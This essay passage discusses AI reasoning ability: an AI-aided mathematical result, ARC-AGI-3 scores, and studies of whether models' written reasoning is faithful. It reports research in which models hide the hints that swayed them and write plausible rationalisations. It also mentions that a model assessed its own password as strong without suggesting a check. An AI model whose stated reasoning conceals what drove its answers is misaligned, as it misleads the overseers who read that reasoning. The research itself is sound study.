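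An earlier result, from August 2026, shows slightly more clearly who did what. Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a new result along the way. It offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another mathematician at the company studied how the result related to earlier work, while a third employee worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check. The people in this account mainly asked the question and examined the answer. Unlike Claude, GPT-5.3-Codex did not recommend an outside check when it called its typed password strong.

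ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning very differently. It puts the player in small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

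The gap of almost 30 points between the two scores shows that the software around a model can make a large difference. Either score is far too high for a system that can't handle unfamiliar tasks at all, as long as the environments were unfamiliar. But developers may have trained the model on similar games after seeing the test. If so, the score would be better evidence that the model learned a type of problem than that it worked out a completely new one. People also get better at puzzles by practicing similar ones, so such training would make the result less surprising but wouldn't be a reason to dismiss it.

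AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet models a year earlier couldn't move eight disks. This is partly because the models have improved, but mistakes also have different consequences in the two tasks. In the Apple study, one wrong move spoiled the whole answer, and the model got no feedback when it made a mistake. Anyone who writes a proof in Lean gets an error message when a step fails and can try again. A mathematician who often drops a minus sign can still prove a difficult theorem by checking each line, but would do badly on a test that stopped at the first wrong sign.

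### Testing whether the steps affect the answer

Even when a model gets a hard problem right, its written steps may not show how it got there. Researchers call the steps faithful if they reflect what led to the answer. To test this, a researcher can ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B, the researcher checks whether the steps mention the note.

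Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so the researcher also has to repeat the question without a hint. Suppose the model switches to B on 30 out of 100 questions with the hint and on 5 without it. The hint accounts for about 25 of the 30 switches. If the model mentions the hint in only 5 of those 25 cases, its steps leave out something that changed its answer in the other 20, or 80% of the time.

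In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a less obvious hint. They gave models several example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this kind of test to reasoning models in 2025. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that they found these models rarely mention the hints that influence them, even though the models write much longer steps.

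If a model's steps leave out a hint it used, they are incomplete, but they may still affect the answer. A student who has seen the answer key may still work through the problem soundly. To test whether the steps matter, Tamera Lanham and colleagues in 2023 cut a model's steps short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same regardless of the steps, they probably didn't produce it. How much the answer depended on the steps varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on them.

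This makes sense if a larger network can solve more problems before it writes anything. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can write out an explanation without needing it. The steps should matter more on problems too long for the network to solve in a single pass. Raju and Netrapalli cite mathematical proofs that writing intermediate steps lets this type of network compute things it otherwise couldn't. In those cases, the network has to use what it has written, though it might not use the text according to its plain meaning.

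In a 2026 experiment reported in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's internal numbers to predict whether it would use a hint. They compared the probes with another language model that read all the written steps. Probes applied before the first step was written predicted use of the hint as well as the model that read the steps, and probes applied after the steps did better.

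The first result suggests that the hint often affects the network before the written reasoning begins, so some of the steps may just justify a choice that the network was already likely to make. But a choice can be predictable without being fixed. A friend may correctly predict, before you have read the menu, that you will order the soup, but you might have changed your mind if the menu had said it contained shellfish.

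Claude 3.5 Haiku gave another unfaithful explanation when it falsely described how it added 36 and 59. The steps were also unfaithful in Chan's River Crossing puzzles, where the answer was right but the steps didn't lead to it. Marcus describes the opposite in work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, where steps that looked correct ended in a wrong answer. A reader can't safely judge from the steps alone how a model got its answer, whether the steps look good or bad.

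### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false explanations of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

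In another of their experiments, people memorized pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated to them. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they chose it because, for example, Tide is the best-known brand or their mother used it. Across several word pairs, learning the pair made the expected answer about twice as common, but people almost never gave the words as a reason.

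Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their choices and give plausible reasons instead. Someone who had only heard about the experiment would suggest much the same reasons. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku did something similar when it described the addition method taught in school.

The stocking experiment has the same design as the tests with planted hints. In both, researchers introduce an influence, confirm that it changes choices, and check whether the explanations mention it. The reply that people do this too is therefore better supported here than it was for Tower of Hanoi. Shoppers who give a false reason for choosing a pair of stockings can still think, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a model can't think.

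Unlike the shoppers, who explained a choice they had already made, a reasoning model writes its steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of its input. A closer human comparison is someone doing long multiplication on paper. If someone else secretly changes a 3 to an 8 in the second line, the final answer will usually be wrong, because the person multiplying is using the numbers on the page. A model that still gives the right answer after the same change may be ignoring its steps, but it may also have corrected the mistake, as a careful person would. Researchers can start to tell these apart by checking whether the later steps correct the 8, carry it forward or continue as if it were still a 3.
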